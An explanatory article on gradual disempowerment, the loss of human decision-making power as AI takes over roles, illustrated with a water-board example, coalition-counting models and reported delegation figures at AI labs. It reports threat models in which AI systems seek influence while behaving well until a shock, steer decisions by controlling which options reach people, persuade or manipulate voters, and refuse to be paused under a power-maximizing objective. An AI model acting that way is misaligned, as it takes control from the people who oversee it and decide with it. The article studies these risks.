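# Human decision-making power as AI takes over roles, and the long-run arrangements meant to preserve it

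## What it means for people to decide

Human decision-making power is the ability of people, acting alone or through institutions, to determine what happens, such as which pipes a city replaces, whom a firm hires or whether a country goes to war. AI systems already do part of the work behind such decisions, and some researchers expect them to do nearly all of it eventually. People could then still hold office, own shares and vote, but lose their say over events. On a large scale, this is usually called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces people in many small steps, which can happen without a seizure of power.

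Proposals for keeping people in charge include dividing control over AI among many parties, limiting what AI may do, giving people AI systems that represent them, and spreading ownership of the AI economy. Another proposal would instead let trusted AI systems govern. Each proposal raises the questions of whether it leaves power with most people or only a few, and whether it can last for generations without making a mistake permanent. These questions are hard to discuss without a clear idea of what deciding consists of, which a small example can help clarify.

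### A water board in four stages

Imagine a city water authority whose five-member board must choose each year which old mains to replace, with three votes needed to carry a motion. Everyone expected this year's work to start in the centre, but three members now want the leaking mains in the east replaced first. Does the work start in the east?

In the authority's early years, staff draft the plan and the board decides, so a majority that wants a different plan can get one. The three members ask for an eastern plan, the engineers estimate its cost, the board passes the motion, and the crews dig in the east. The staff still have some influence, because most members don't know the pipes as the staff do, and a tired board will approve many pages it hasn't read.

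Then AI drafts the plan and the board decides. The work still starts in the east if the members can get an eastern plan out of the system and can tell whether its cost estimate is any good. They can do so while there are engineers on the payroll to check the figures. Without those engineers, if the system prices the eastern plan at double the central one, the members can't check the estimate and will probably drop the idea. So the work usually starts where the board wants, but this depends on having staff who understand pipes.

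Later, AI decides and the board approves. The system picks the streets, books the contractors and sends the board a finished programme. The members can vote it down, but they can't easily replace it with an eastern programme, because nobody at the authority has drawn one up in years and the contractors' prices lapse at the end of the month. If they reject it, they get much the same programme a few weeks later, or the city has none.

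In the last case, AI acts and the board reads a yearly report. The members wanted pipes replaced in the east, but they learn in March that crews replaced forty kilometres of main in the centre. Their preference had no effect on that work. It might affect next year's, but only if the system takes instructions and the members can find out whether it followed them.

The law governing the authority is the same throughout. The five members hold the same seats, draw the same allowance and can pass the same resolutions. Someone who read only the statute and bylaws could not tell the first arrangement from the last.

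### Authority, delegation and reversibility

The board kept its formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, such as a vote, an office or a signature. It lost most of its effective authority, which is the ability to change what happens. People have effective authority when the outcome would have been different if they had wanted something else. They can get what they want without having this authority. A board that had wanted the centre all along would be satisfied in all four arrangements, but by the end it would have got the centre even if it had wanted something else.

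The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew a similar distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, between the right to decide and "real" authority, meaning effective control over decisions. Their opening example is a company in which shareholders have limited control over the directors, the top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. They attribute this to unequal information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less than the subordinate will hold back for fear of choosing something worse.

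Their model makes this exact. A principal (here, the board) learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and then takes her favourite project, worth *B* to her. Otherwise she accepts the suggestion of her agent, who has one to make with probability *e*. The agent suggests his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If informing herself costs *g(E)*, her expected payoff is

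*u* = *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g(E)*

Raising *E* is therefore worth (1 − *eα*)·*B* per unit, before subtracting the cost. That comes to 0.7*B* with a middling human adviser (say *e* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.6), but only about 0.06*B* with an AI system that nearly always has an answer and shares nearly all of the board's aims (say *e* = 0.99 and *α* = 0.95). These numbers are only illustrations, and the original model concerns human subordinates. The better and more loyal the adviser, the less reason the board has to investigate for itself. A board that has stopped investigating is also unlikely to notice if *α* later falls.

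A veto falls between deciding and merely watching. It is the power to block a proposal but not to replace it. The water board has a veto when it ratifies the system's finished programme. A veto's value depends on what happens after a proposal is blocked. The members could block a new reservoir for years because the city would keep using the old one. But blocking tomorrow's pumping schedule would leave the taps dry, so a veto over the schedule gives them very little power.

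The definition of effective authority has an awkward case. Suppose the AI system correctly infers what the board's members want and does it without being asked, so that it would have started in the east if they had wanted that. By the definition, the board has effective authority even though it never does anything. That seems right, but the board's authority now depends on the system's disposition to follow the members' wishes, which they may be unable to check. If that disposition changed, the board would lose its authority, and the members would need a way to take the decision back.

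Delegation means handing a decision to another person or an AI system while keeping the right to take it back. (Aghion and Tirole use the word for a stronger transfer, after which the principal can no longer overrule the agent.) Delegation is common and mostly harmless. A patient under anaesthetic has no effective authority over her operation, but she chose the surgeon, could have sought a second opinion, and will find out afterwards whether the operation worked. If the surgeon is bad at his job, colleagues can notice, the hospital can stop him operating, and other surgeons can do the work. A civil service makes far more decisions than its ministers could review, and according to Aghion and Tirole, even a president has effective control over only a few of the executive branch's decisions. Still, auditors, courts and newspapers examine what officials do, and a new government can change their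 instructions or replace the senior ones.

People don't lose power by delegating in this way as long as they can judge the work and withdraw the task. Judging the work requires someone other than the delegate who can tell good work from bad. Withdrawing the task requires a legal right to do so, someone else to do the job, and enough time for the handover. Reversibility means the practical ability to return a decision to people after they have delegated it, including the necessary skills and institutions.

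While its engineers are still there, the water board can take back the drafting of plans with one resolution and a few late evenings of work. Ten years after the last engineer retired, the board would have the same right to withdraw, but it would face a long search for people who can run a water network and would depend on the AI system in the meantime. Margaret Mitchell, an AI research scientist at Hugging Face, described this problem in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, saying that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and that when something then breaks there may be no human able to fix it.

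How much people lose by taking a decision back from an AI also matters. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines a corporate board that changes direction against its AI's advice, after which the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board had effective authority, since it did change the outcome, but using that authority led to a heavy loss. The profile also imagines officials who do not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change what those systems do. Those officials are worse off than the board, because they could not get a different result even if they were willing to accept a heavy loss.

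### Three neighbouring worries

The worry about decision-making power is different from the worry about jobs, though people often confuse them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, did make a forecast about jobs. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he expected an abrupt end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. But a water authority could lay off all its meter readers without reducing its board's power, and the board's five members could be well paid and have nothing to decide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss of decisions at the scale of an economy and calls it relative disempowerment. Output grows quickly and households keep their wealth and purchasing power, perhaps through shares or a basic income, while people make a shrinking proportion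 of economic decisions. The two worries are connected, because people whose work nobody needs lose bargaining power, the influence they have because institutions need their work, taxes, consent or obedience.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without a sudden jump in what AI can do and without the violent takeover of familiar stories, in which an AI system deceives its makers for a while and then seizes control all at once. Nothing in the water board's history resembles an attack, and each step probably saved money and shortened meetings. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that the loss might not feel like one and could come as "a convenience, a relief". If so, there may be no moment when people can see that they need to resist.

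People can lose the power to decide even when AI obeys them. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the systems follow human directions, but competition still pushes people to hand more and more over to them. Suppose the water board told its system in the first year to keep the cost per litre as low as possible. The system follows that instruction for a decade, and the eastern mains keep leaking because repairing them never lowers the cost enough.

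A really helpful system might notice the problem and bring it to the board, along with an eastern plan that the members could understand, if its makers had built it to serve the members' considered wishes and the members wanted to hear about the matter. A system that only carries out its standing instructions gives no such protection. Whose instructions it follows also matters, since a system can fully obey the general manager, or the company that supplied it, and leave the board no better informed.

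### History of the idea

The idea that machines might end up in charge dates back at least to the nineteenth century, when Samuel Butler explored it in his novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing had Butler in mind when he gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not discuss how this would happen.

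In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that machines are in theory always open to human criticism, but argued that the criticism may arrive long after it could do any good. Because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His evidence was modest. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, draughts programs of the time could beat the people who had written them, and their programmers could not foresee their tactics.

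Two of Wiener's illustrations are close to the water board example. In one, a factory owner programs his bottle factory for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In the other, a clever Greek slave serves a duller Roman. The Roman had all the formal authority, but Wiener supposed that the slave must often have directed his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes. Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, which is a stronger claim than the water board example needs.

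The modern version of the worry owes a lot to *What failure looks like*, a post that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. The post tells a story in two parts and rejects the picture of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes it far easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. Police forces get better at lowering reported crime, but not necessarily at preventing crime. Investors still own their shares and try to use their profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. Human reasoning gradually stops steering events, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

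In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as doing so serves that goal, until a war or some other shock sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover. Christiano also allowed for a quieter ending, in which leaders find that despite their "nominal authority" they do not control their own institutions. For example, a general might give an order that has no effect.

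Both parts describe what follows if people fail to solve what Christiano calls intent alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. So the post doesn't show that obedient systems would lead to the same outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues took that step in January 2025, when they coined the term "gradual disempowerment". They argued that institutions serve people largely because they need people, that AI could remove this need, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would therefore not be enough. A peer-reviewed version appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view, so acceptance did not mean that anyone had observed the process.

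In 2026 the idea reached general news. CBS News explained it using a fictional hammer manufacturer that must replace its staff with robots because a rival has done so, and warned of a future in which people are only "approvers". In October, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* more cautiously described the broad loss of influence as a possible future, "not a measured outcome".

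Several people outside the original group of authors share the worry, including Boudreaux. Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS News that he puts gradual disempowerment at the very top of his list. The computer scientist Stuart Russell approaches the worry from Turing's perspective. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he called human control essential and asked how people could keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves.

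Carl Shulman, one of the doubters, commented on Christiano's 2019 post that the in-between scenarios looked unstable to him. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. 80,000 Hours recommends more work on the problem but is "very uncertain" how likely any of the scenarios are. Two of the possible objections it lists are that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, and that a world AI systems ran well might not be a catastrophe.

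## A formal test of who decides

When one person makes one decision, effective authority is easy to test by asking whether the outcome would have changed if she had wanted something else. The test is harder to apply to a board of five. If a motion passes four to one, it would still have passed had any one of the four changed sides, so no single vote looks necessary, even though the four members together decided the outcome.

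Moon and Boudreaux (2026) deal with this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* by asking which groups can settle a choice. Alvin Moon, a mathematician, and Boudreaux both work at RAND. Their model comes from social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as the study of how a group can turn its members' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise.

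### Counting decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose members, when they agree, settle the outcome regardless of what everyone else wants. Social choice theorists usually apply the idea to one pair of options at a time. A coalition is decisive for *x* over *y* if *x* beats *y* whenever all its members prefer *x*. A coalition may be decisive for some choices and not for others, as when a finance committee sets the water tariff but has no say over the water mains. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

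Any three of the water board's five members can carry a motion, so every group of three or more is a decisive coalition. There are sixteen such coalitions. The minimal ones are the 5!/(3!·2!) = 10 groups of three, since any larger group can lose a member and still win.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions (roughly, how widely the power to settle choices is spread), the size of the minimal coalitions, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are human. With five people on the water board, there are ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three humans, and each board member belongs to six of them. Giving some of the seats to AI systems changes the composition as follows.

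| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Giving one of the five seats to an AI removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, even though people still hold the other four seats. With two AI seats, the three remaining people can win without an AI vote only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the two remaining people always need an AI vote to win, while the AI members can win without any human votes. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human membership for high-stakes fields. A rule requiring at least one person in every minimal coalition would limit this board to two AI seats.

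An auditor could easily miss the importance of the third seat, because the average number of people in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with every seat, from 3 to 2.4 to 1.8 to 1.2, and the size and distribution of the coalitions don't change.

Those two measures matter more for "human disenfranchisement", in which fewer people take part in the decision, than for "AI enfranchisement", in which AI votes replace human votes. These are two of the three pathways by which, according to Moon and Boudreaux, AI reduces human agency. Suppose two of the five members retire, software takes over their committee work, and nobody fills their seats. The board of three now has three minimal coalitions of two people each. The coalitions are still entirely human, but it takes fewer people to control the board. If two more members leave, one person makes every decision.

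### Winning without a vote

The remaining pathway is agenda control, the power to choose which options reach the people who decide, and in what order. Suppose a works committee of three people must choose among replacing mains in the east (A), replacing mains in the centre (B) and renewing the pumps (C). The first member ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. The AI system that prepares their papers has no vote, but it picks the order in which they compare the options, two at a time.

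A beats B by two votes to one, because the first and third members prefer it. B beats C with the votes of the first and second, and C beats A with the votes of the second and third. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whichever option comes up last will win. If the committee starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, B wins in the end, and if it starts with A against B, C does.

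The members could try to look ahead. If A faces B first, they know that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between C and B. The first member likes C least, so she votes for B even though she prefers A, and B wins. This doesn't help the committee much, because a system that expects such voting can still get any of the three results by changing the order. Starting with B against C now leads to C, and starting with C against A leads to A.

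If each of the three members were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen, would produce such a circle. In all the others, one option beats both of its rivals, so it wins in any voting order that includes it.

Leaving an option out works much more often. Suppose all five members of the full board would put the east first, but the system offers them only the centre and the pumps. They will choose one of those two unless somebody thinks to ask for the east. Boudreaux, in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, called this kind of influence "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options an AI has excluded. Human clerks and committee chairs can do the same, but members may find it easier to question a clerk about what he left out.

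The works committee has three minimal coalitions of two people each throughout this example, so counting its votes would show complete human control. An auditor can find the problem only by treating the preparation of the papers as part of the decision and asking who could change the result at that stage. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers build evaluations to detect both when AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people and when they reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions.

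### The end state

Majority rule can produce circular rankings, and a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 shows how hard these are to avoid. Arrow proved that if a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, follows unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair using only people's views of that pair, it makes one person a dictator. A standard proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, and repeats this step until only one person is left.

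Moon and Boudreaux's model has a similar end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They propose it as a reference point for monitoring, so that people can see how close they are to permanently losing their say. The definition doesn't specify who belongs to the coalition. It could be an AI system, a clique of directors, or one person whose AI systems do the work that officials and soldiers used to do. The label on a seat also may not show who controls it. If one company supplied the AI systems in three of the water board's seats and could instruct all of them, the company's managers would run the board, even though the table would show one all-AI coalition.

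Taken literally, the definition also covers a rule of unanimity. If the board could act only when all five members agreed, the whole board would be its only minimal coalition and would be decisive for everything. Each member would have a veto, which is close to the opposite of a dictatorship, though the vetoes might keep the city from replacing old pipes. So whether having only one minimal coalition is a concern depends on how large it is and who is in it.

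Counting coalitions also doesn't explain why the end state would be permanent, since a single ruler could in principle restore the old board. Boudreaux gave three reasons to expect that power given to AI would be hard to recover: the AI systems would have to choose to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. Those reasons are plausible, but they depend on how the systems behave and on what people have kept in reserve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, which it defines as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to restore it. Moon and Boudreaux themselves advise testing whether an organisation could still restore human decision-making,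 and counting coalitions cannot replace that test.

### Where counting votes falls short

The water board shows the main weakness of the approach. An auditor has to work out where the decision happens before counting anything, and that is the difficult part. The board's five members kept their seats while they went from choosing the plan to reading about it in a yearly report, so a count of seats gives ten all-human minimal coalitions at every stage. The same calculation, applied to every person or system that could change where the crews dig, would show the AI system deciding alone at the last stage.

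The table also treats every vote as independent. Suppose two AI members of a five-member board run the same software and always vote together. If the pair and each of the three people vote by coin toss, the pair will determine the result 75 per cent of the time, because its two votes matter unless all three people agree. Each person will determine the result 25 per cent of the time. If all five members were independent, the figure would be 37.5 per cent for each. The minimal coalitions are the same in both cases, although the AI pair has gained influence at the people's expense.

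Persuasion causes a different problem. If an AI system talks three members into replacing the central mains, the winning coalition is entirely human, and the members may even have been right to listen. But if the system could have talked them into the eastern plan just as easily, the system holds much of the effective authority. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes the same problem at the scale of a society. Some people want AI to follow the public's combined values, and Baum points out that others could manipulate those values first, so that even a perfect aggregation would combine altered preferences.

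A count of votes is also a poor measure of members' competence or their dependence on the system. Three members who can't check a cost estimate are formally as decisive as three engineers, and they remain decisive even if rejecting the system's plan would cut off the water.

### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) accounts better for competence and dependence. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. Having power over one's surroundings isn't enough for control, because a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will stay hungry.

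On this account, being in control requires four things. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop in which they sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls "requisite variety". Finally, the people and systems doing the work must have goals that fit together well enough.

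The water board could win every vote and still fail on any of these. It can't set a goal if its members never agree on one. The loop breaks if leak figures reach the members only after the contractors' prices have lapsed. The board lacks variety if ten mains burst in one night and it has crews for three. Its goals don't fit together if it wants fewer leaks but pays contractors by the metre, since they will prefer to lay pipe where the digging is easy.

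This account also covers cases where people lose control and no AI gains it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. The judges and editors still make all the decisions, but they can't sort through the material well enough to achieve their aims. AI far below superintelligence can cause this kind of loss without changing which coalitions are decisive.

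Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals, so their framework is a checklist rather than a score. A board could pass by choosing very modest goals. Anyone using the framework must also specify who is in control and at what level, because one group may have control that another has lost. A clique with good information and loyal crews could meet all four conditions even if no one else in the city met any. Moon and Boudreaux's measures are better for detecting that kind of concentration.

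### Human power as an AI's objective

Some researchers want a measure of human power for a more ambitious purpose, which is to give it to an AI system as its goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a system that tends to choose actions which increase people's power, where most AI training would reward the system for completing particular tasks. A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), builds the measure in five steps:

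1. *C*, how capable one person is of attaining one possible goal from the present situation
2. *I*, that person's power, which combines *C* over the goals she might have
3. *P*, the power of everyone at one moment, which combines *I* over people
4. *T*, human power along one possible future, which combines *P* over time
5. *L*, the long-term objective, which combines *T* over the possible futures

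The second step is very close to the definition of effective authority. Suppose a board member would get new central mains no matter what she wanted. Her *C* is high for the central mains but zero for the eastern and northern mains, so her power is small.

The third step determines whether the system favours most people or a few. For example, if three people could have power levels of 9, 1 and 1, or of 3 each, adding the levels favours the first arrangement, by 11 to 9, while multiplying them favours the second, by 27 to 9. Any AI system with such an objective would need some rule for combining people's power, and whoever picked the rule would be making a large political decision.

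The 2025 paper analyses simple situations and tests the approach in a gridworld, a small simulated environment made of squares. The desirable behaviours it lists include offering people a large but not overwhelming number of options and thinking carefully before offering harmful ones. This is agenda control, though it serves the people choosing. The paper also lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs, moving power from some people to others, and sometimes refusing to be paused or destroyed.

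*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased aggregate human power. This defence depends heavily on the measure being right. If the measure were wrong, people would have good reason to pause the system, but the system might refuse at that point. The paper does call for thorough independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

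### What anyone has measured

Little of this work rests on measurements of real decisions. Moon and Boudreaux write that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, and that existing AI evaluations don't assess it. In June 2026 Boudreaux said they were still developing "agency audits" for this purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki express the gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them as *G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control), but add that neither quantity has an agreed numerical measure.

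Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks fall within the AI's authority. An organisation could get much of this from its records. But a low override rate might mean either that people have stopped thinking or that the AI is giving them what they want.

A simulation in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. At each step, the program compares the actions that a simulated human and an AI are likely to propose. If these are similar enough, the AI's action goes ahead, and if they are very different, the human's does. In between, the program picks one at random, and the human's is more likely to be picked as the disagreement grows. The program records the share of steps at which the human's action goes ahead. If the human and the AI always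 agreed, this share would be zero, even though the human would still prevail in any serious disagreement.

More elaborate formulas can mislead too. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) measures an AI's "epistemic autonomy", or how independently of its human supervisor it forms beliefs, as 1 − *I*(*B*ₐ; *B*ₕ)/*H*(*B*ₐ). Here *H* is the uncertainty in the AI's beliefs and *I* is the information they share with the supervisor's. But shared information is the same in both directions, so an AI whose supervisor believes everything it reports would score near zero, just as if it had learned everything from her. Tibebu and Shemtaga use this and other measures to prove that, under their assumptions, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four basic conditions once autonomy passes a certain level. Their computational tests used 3,000 synthetic groups of humans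 and AI systems.

An experiment with experts comes closer to measuring effective authority directly. At the AI company Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect on their final policy recommendations was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. Because the researchers set the agent's preference at random, they could detect its influence by checking whether the outcome followed, even though the agent had no vote. An auditor could run the same test on a water board, using choices where either answer would be safe.

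## How decisions pass to AI systems one delegation at a time

The water authority's board handed control of the network to an AI system by agreeing to several smaller changes, each of which had a good case behind it at the time. Nobody there proposed the final arrangement, in which the system runs the network and the board reads about it in March. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar to happen across whole economies, mainly because organisations that delegate will outcompete those that refuse.

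### Why each step makes sense

The process starts when AI becomes cheaper or better than people at some task. Suppose four engineers need three months to draft the yearly programme, and an AI system produces a draft of similar quality over a weekend. A manager who turns the system down has to justify the extra cost to water customers. The cost advantage also tends to grow. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, whereas each human expert needs years of training. Employers also owe their staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, but have few similar obligations when they use software.

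An organisation that delegates work to an AI system will probably begin with a task it can check. If the system's drafts are poor, the manager can hand the work back to the engineers. After a few good years, the manager will check less, because checking takes as much effort as ever and turns up fewer mistakes.

If the organisation is a private firm, its rivals now have to compete with its lower prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to delegate to spread from routine tasks to decisions about investment, suppliers and the use of resources, until firms that insist on strict human oversight can barely compete. A managing director might hand over these decisions even if she thinks doing so is bad for society, because if she alone refuses, most of her customers will go to a competitor that has handed them over, and society will be no better off.

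People stop training for a role when they expect AI to take it over, sometimes before AI can fill it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students and employers expect software to design pipe networks in ten years, students have little reason to spend five years learning how, and employers have little reason to pay for the course. The resulting shortage of engineers makes further delegation more likely, even if the software turns out worse than expected.

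AI research itself offers a hint of this. In July 2026, The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reported that human internships were likely to be scarce at the AI company OpenAI. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. One researcher's preference is weak evidence about hiring, but it is understandable, because he gets better help this summer, while any resulting shortage of experienced researchers would come ten years later.

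By this point, taking the decision back is expensive, and paying to keep the option open can look wasteful. Suppose a reserve team of engineers costs the water authority £300,000 a year. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the AI system will fail in a way that only engineers can repair, and without them the damage would come to £10 million. The expected loss is £200,000 a year, so the board saves money by letting the team go. But if the team could also cover two neighbouring authorities that face the same risk, and the failures came in different years, it would be worth £600,000 a year to the three of them. Unless they agree to share one team, at £100,000 each, each authority will sensibly dismiss its own engineers.

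### An illustrative growth model

Competition can shift decisions to AI even if no firm ever changes its mind. In the following example, which is illustrative and doesn't use estimated growth rates, firms that delegate to AI grow by 15 per cent a year and all the others by 5 per cent. The delegators start with 10 per cent of the market. Their share after *t* years is

*S* = 0.1 × 1.15ᵗ / (0.1 × 1.15ᵗ + 0.9 × 1.05ᵗ)

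The delegators start with 10 per cent of the market and grow 15 per cent a year, while the other firms grow 5 per cent a year. The delegators' share reaches 41 per cent after 20 years and 81 per cent after 40. The other firms are by then seven times their original size, so their managers may feel that refusing to delegate has worked well.

The result depends heavily on the growth gap. If the other firms always grow by 5 per cent, the delegators do as follows.

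| Delegators' yearly growth | Share after 20 years | Share after 40 years | Years until they hold half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 14% | 19% | 116 |
| 10% | 22% | 42% | 47 |
| 15% | 41% | 81% | 24 |
| 25% | 78% | 99% | 13 |

The gap also has to last. If the other firms closed it after ten years by finding different ways to cut costs, the delegators would stop at 22 per cent of the market. Forty years of growth at 15 per cent is hard to believe in most industries, since sales would grow to 268 times their starting level.

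Human judgement could narrow the gap. If firms that kept people in charge avoided enough bad decisions to grow by 9 per cent instead of 5, the delegators would have 24 per cent of the market after 20 years and 49 per cent after 40. If human judgement added ten points of growth, the delegators' share would not rise above the original 10 per cent.

A firm could also use AI for most of its work but leave people the decisions they make better than AI does. Suppose such mixed firms start with a tenth of the market and grow by 17 per cent a year, full delegators start with another tenth and grow by 15 per cent, and the rest grow by 5 per cent. After 40 years the mixed firms hold 62 per cent of the market, the full delegators 31 per cent and the rest less than 7 per cent. Competition would then favour keeping people in charge, but only of decisions where their judgement helped the firm grow. In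 this model, a firm gains no market share from a human decision that helps its town but not its sales.

### Institutions without competitors

Neither the water authority nor a ministry has a rival that could take its customers, so the growth model doesn't apply directly. Comparisons with cheaper authorities might still push the water authority's managers to delegate. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a process that works without market competition. The paper concerns a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

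Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, less visible risks. Sahoo supposes that AI systems select and amplify the news officials see according to how well it holds attention. Officials then always have something urgent to deal with, and careful human discussion starts to look like a delay. When they skip it, they get less practice at it, which makes skipping it more sensible next time. Experts in prevention leave or get transferred to emergency work. At a water authority, for example, the engineer who studies corrosion would spend her year repairing burst mains, and eventually nobody would know which pipes were about to fail.

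Sahoo models this process with linked equations. In the simulations, people's capacity to contest AI decisions falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for challenging decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These dates depend on the equations and can't be checked against a real case, because no government of this kind exists. The safeguards fail in the simulations because a right to challenge decisions needs skilled people to use it, and this explanation is more useful than the dates.

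Sahoo's claim that rational institutions will not pay to rebuild lost capacity seems too strong. Governments pay for fire brigades that spend much of their time waiting. Sahoo's own proposals also depend on institutions being willing to maintain capacity before it is needed. They include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate on high-impact choices even when AI would be faster.

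### How far delegation has gone

The most detailed figures come from AI companies measuring themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that staff merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

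Other reported figures are much lower. In January, Fortune (2026) noted that Microsoft's chief executive had said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30 per cent of the company's code. It also cited a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub in the United States, and less elsewhere. These figures are older than Anthropic's, which may explain some of the difference.

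Anthropic also tries to measure who leads the work, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work is at or above the level at which AI does large parts under close human direction, and none is fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages, which may show who did the work but are probably weak evidence of who could have changed the result.

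OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the company's research organisation. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be anything from a small correction to a change of plan, so the figure is mainly evidence that researchers could not leave the agents unattended.

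Outside reviewers have had limited evidence for checking such claims. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's judgement in February 2026 that its latest model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

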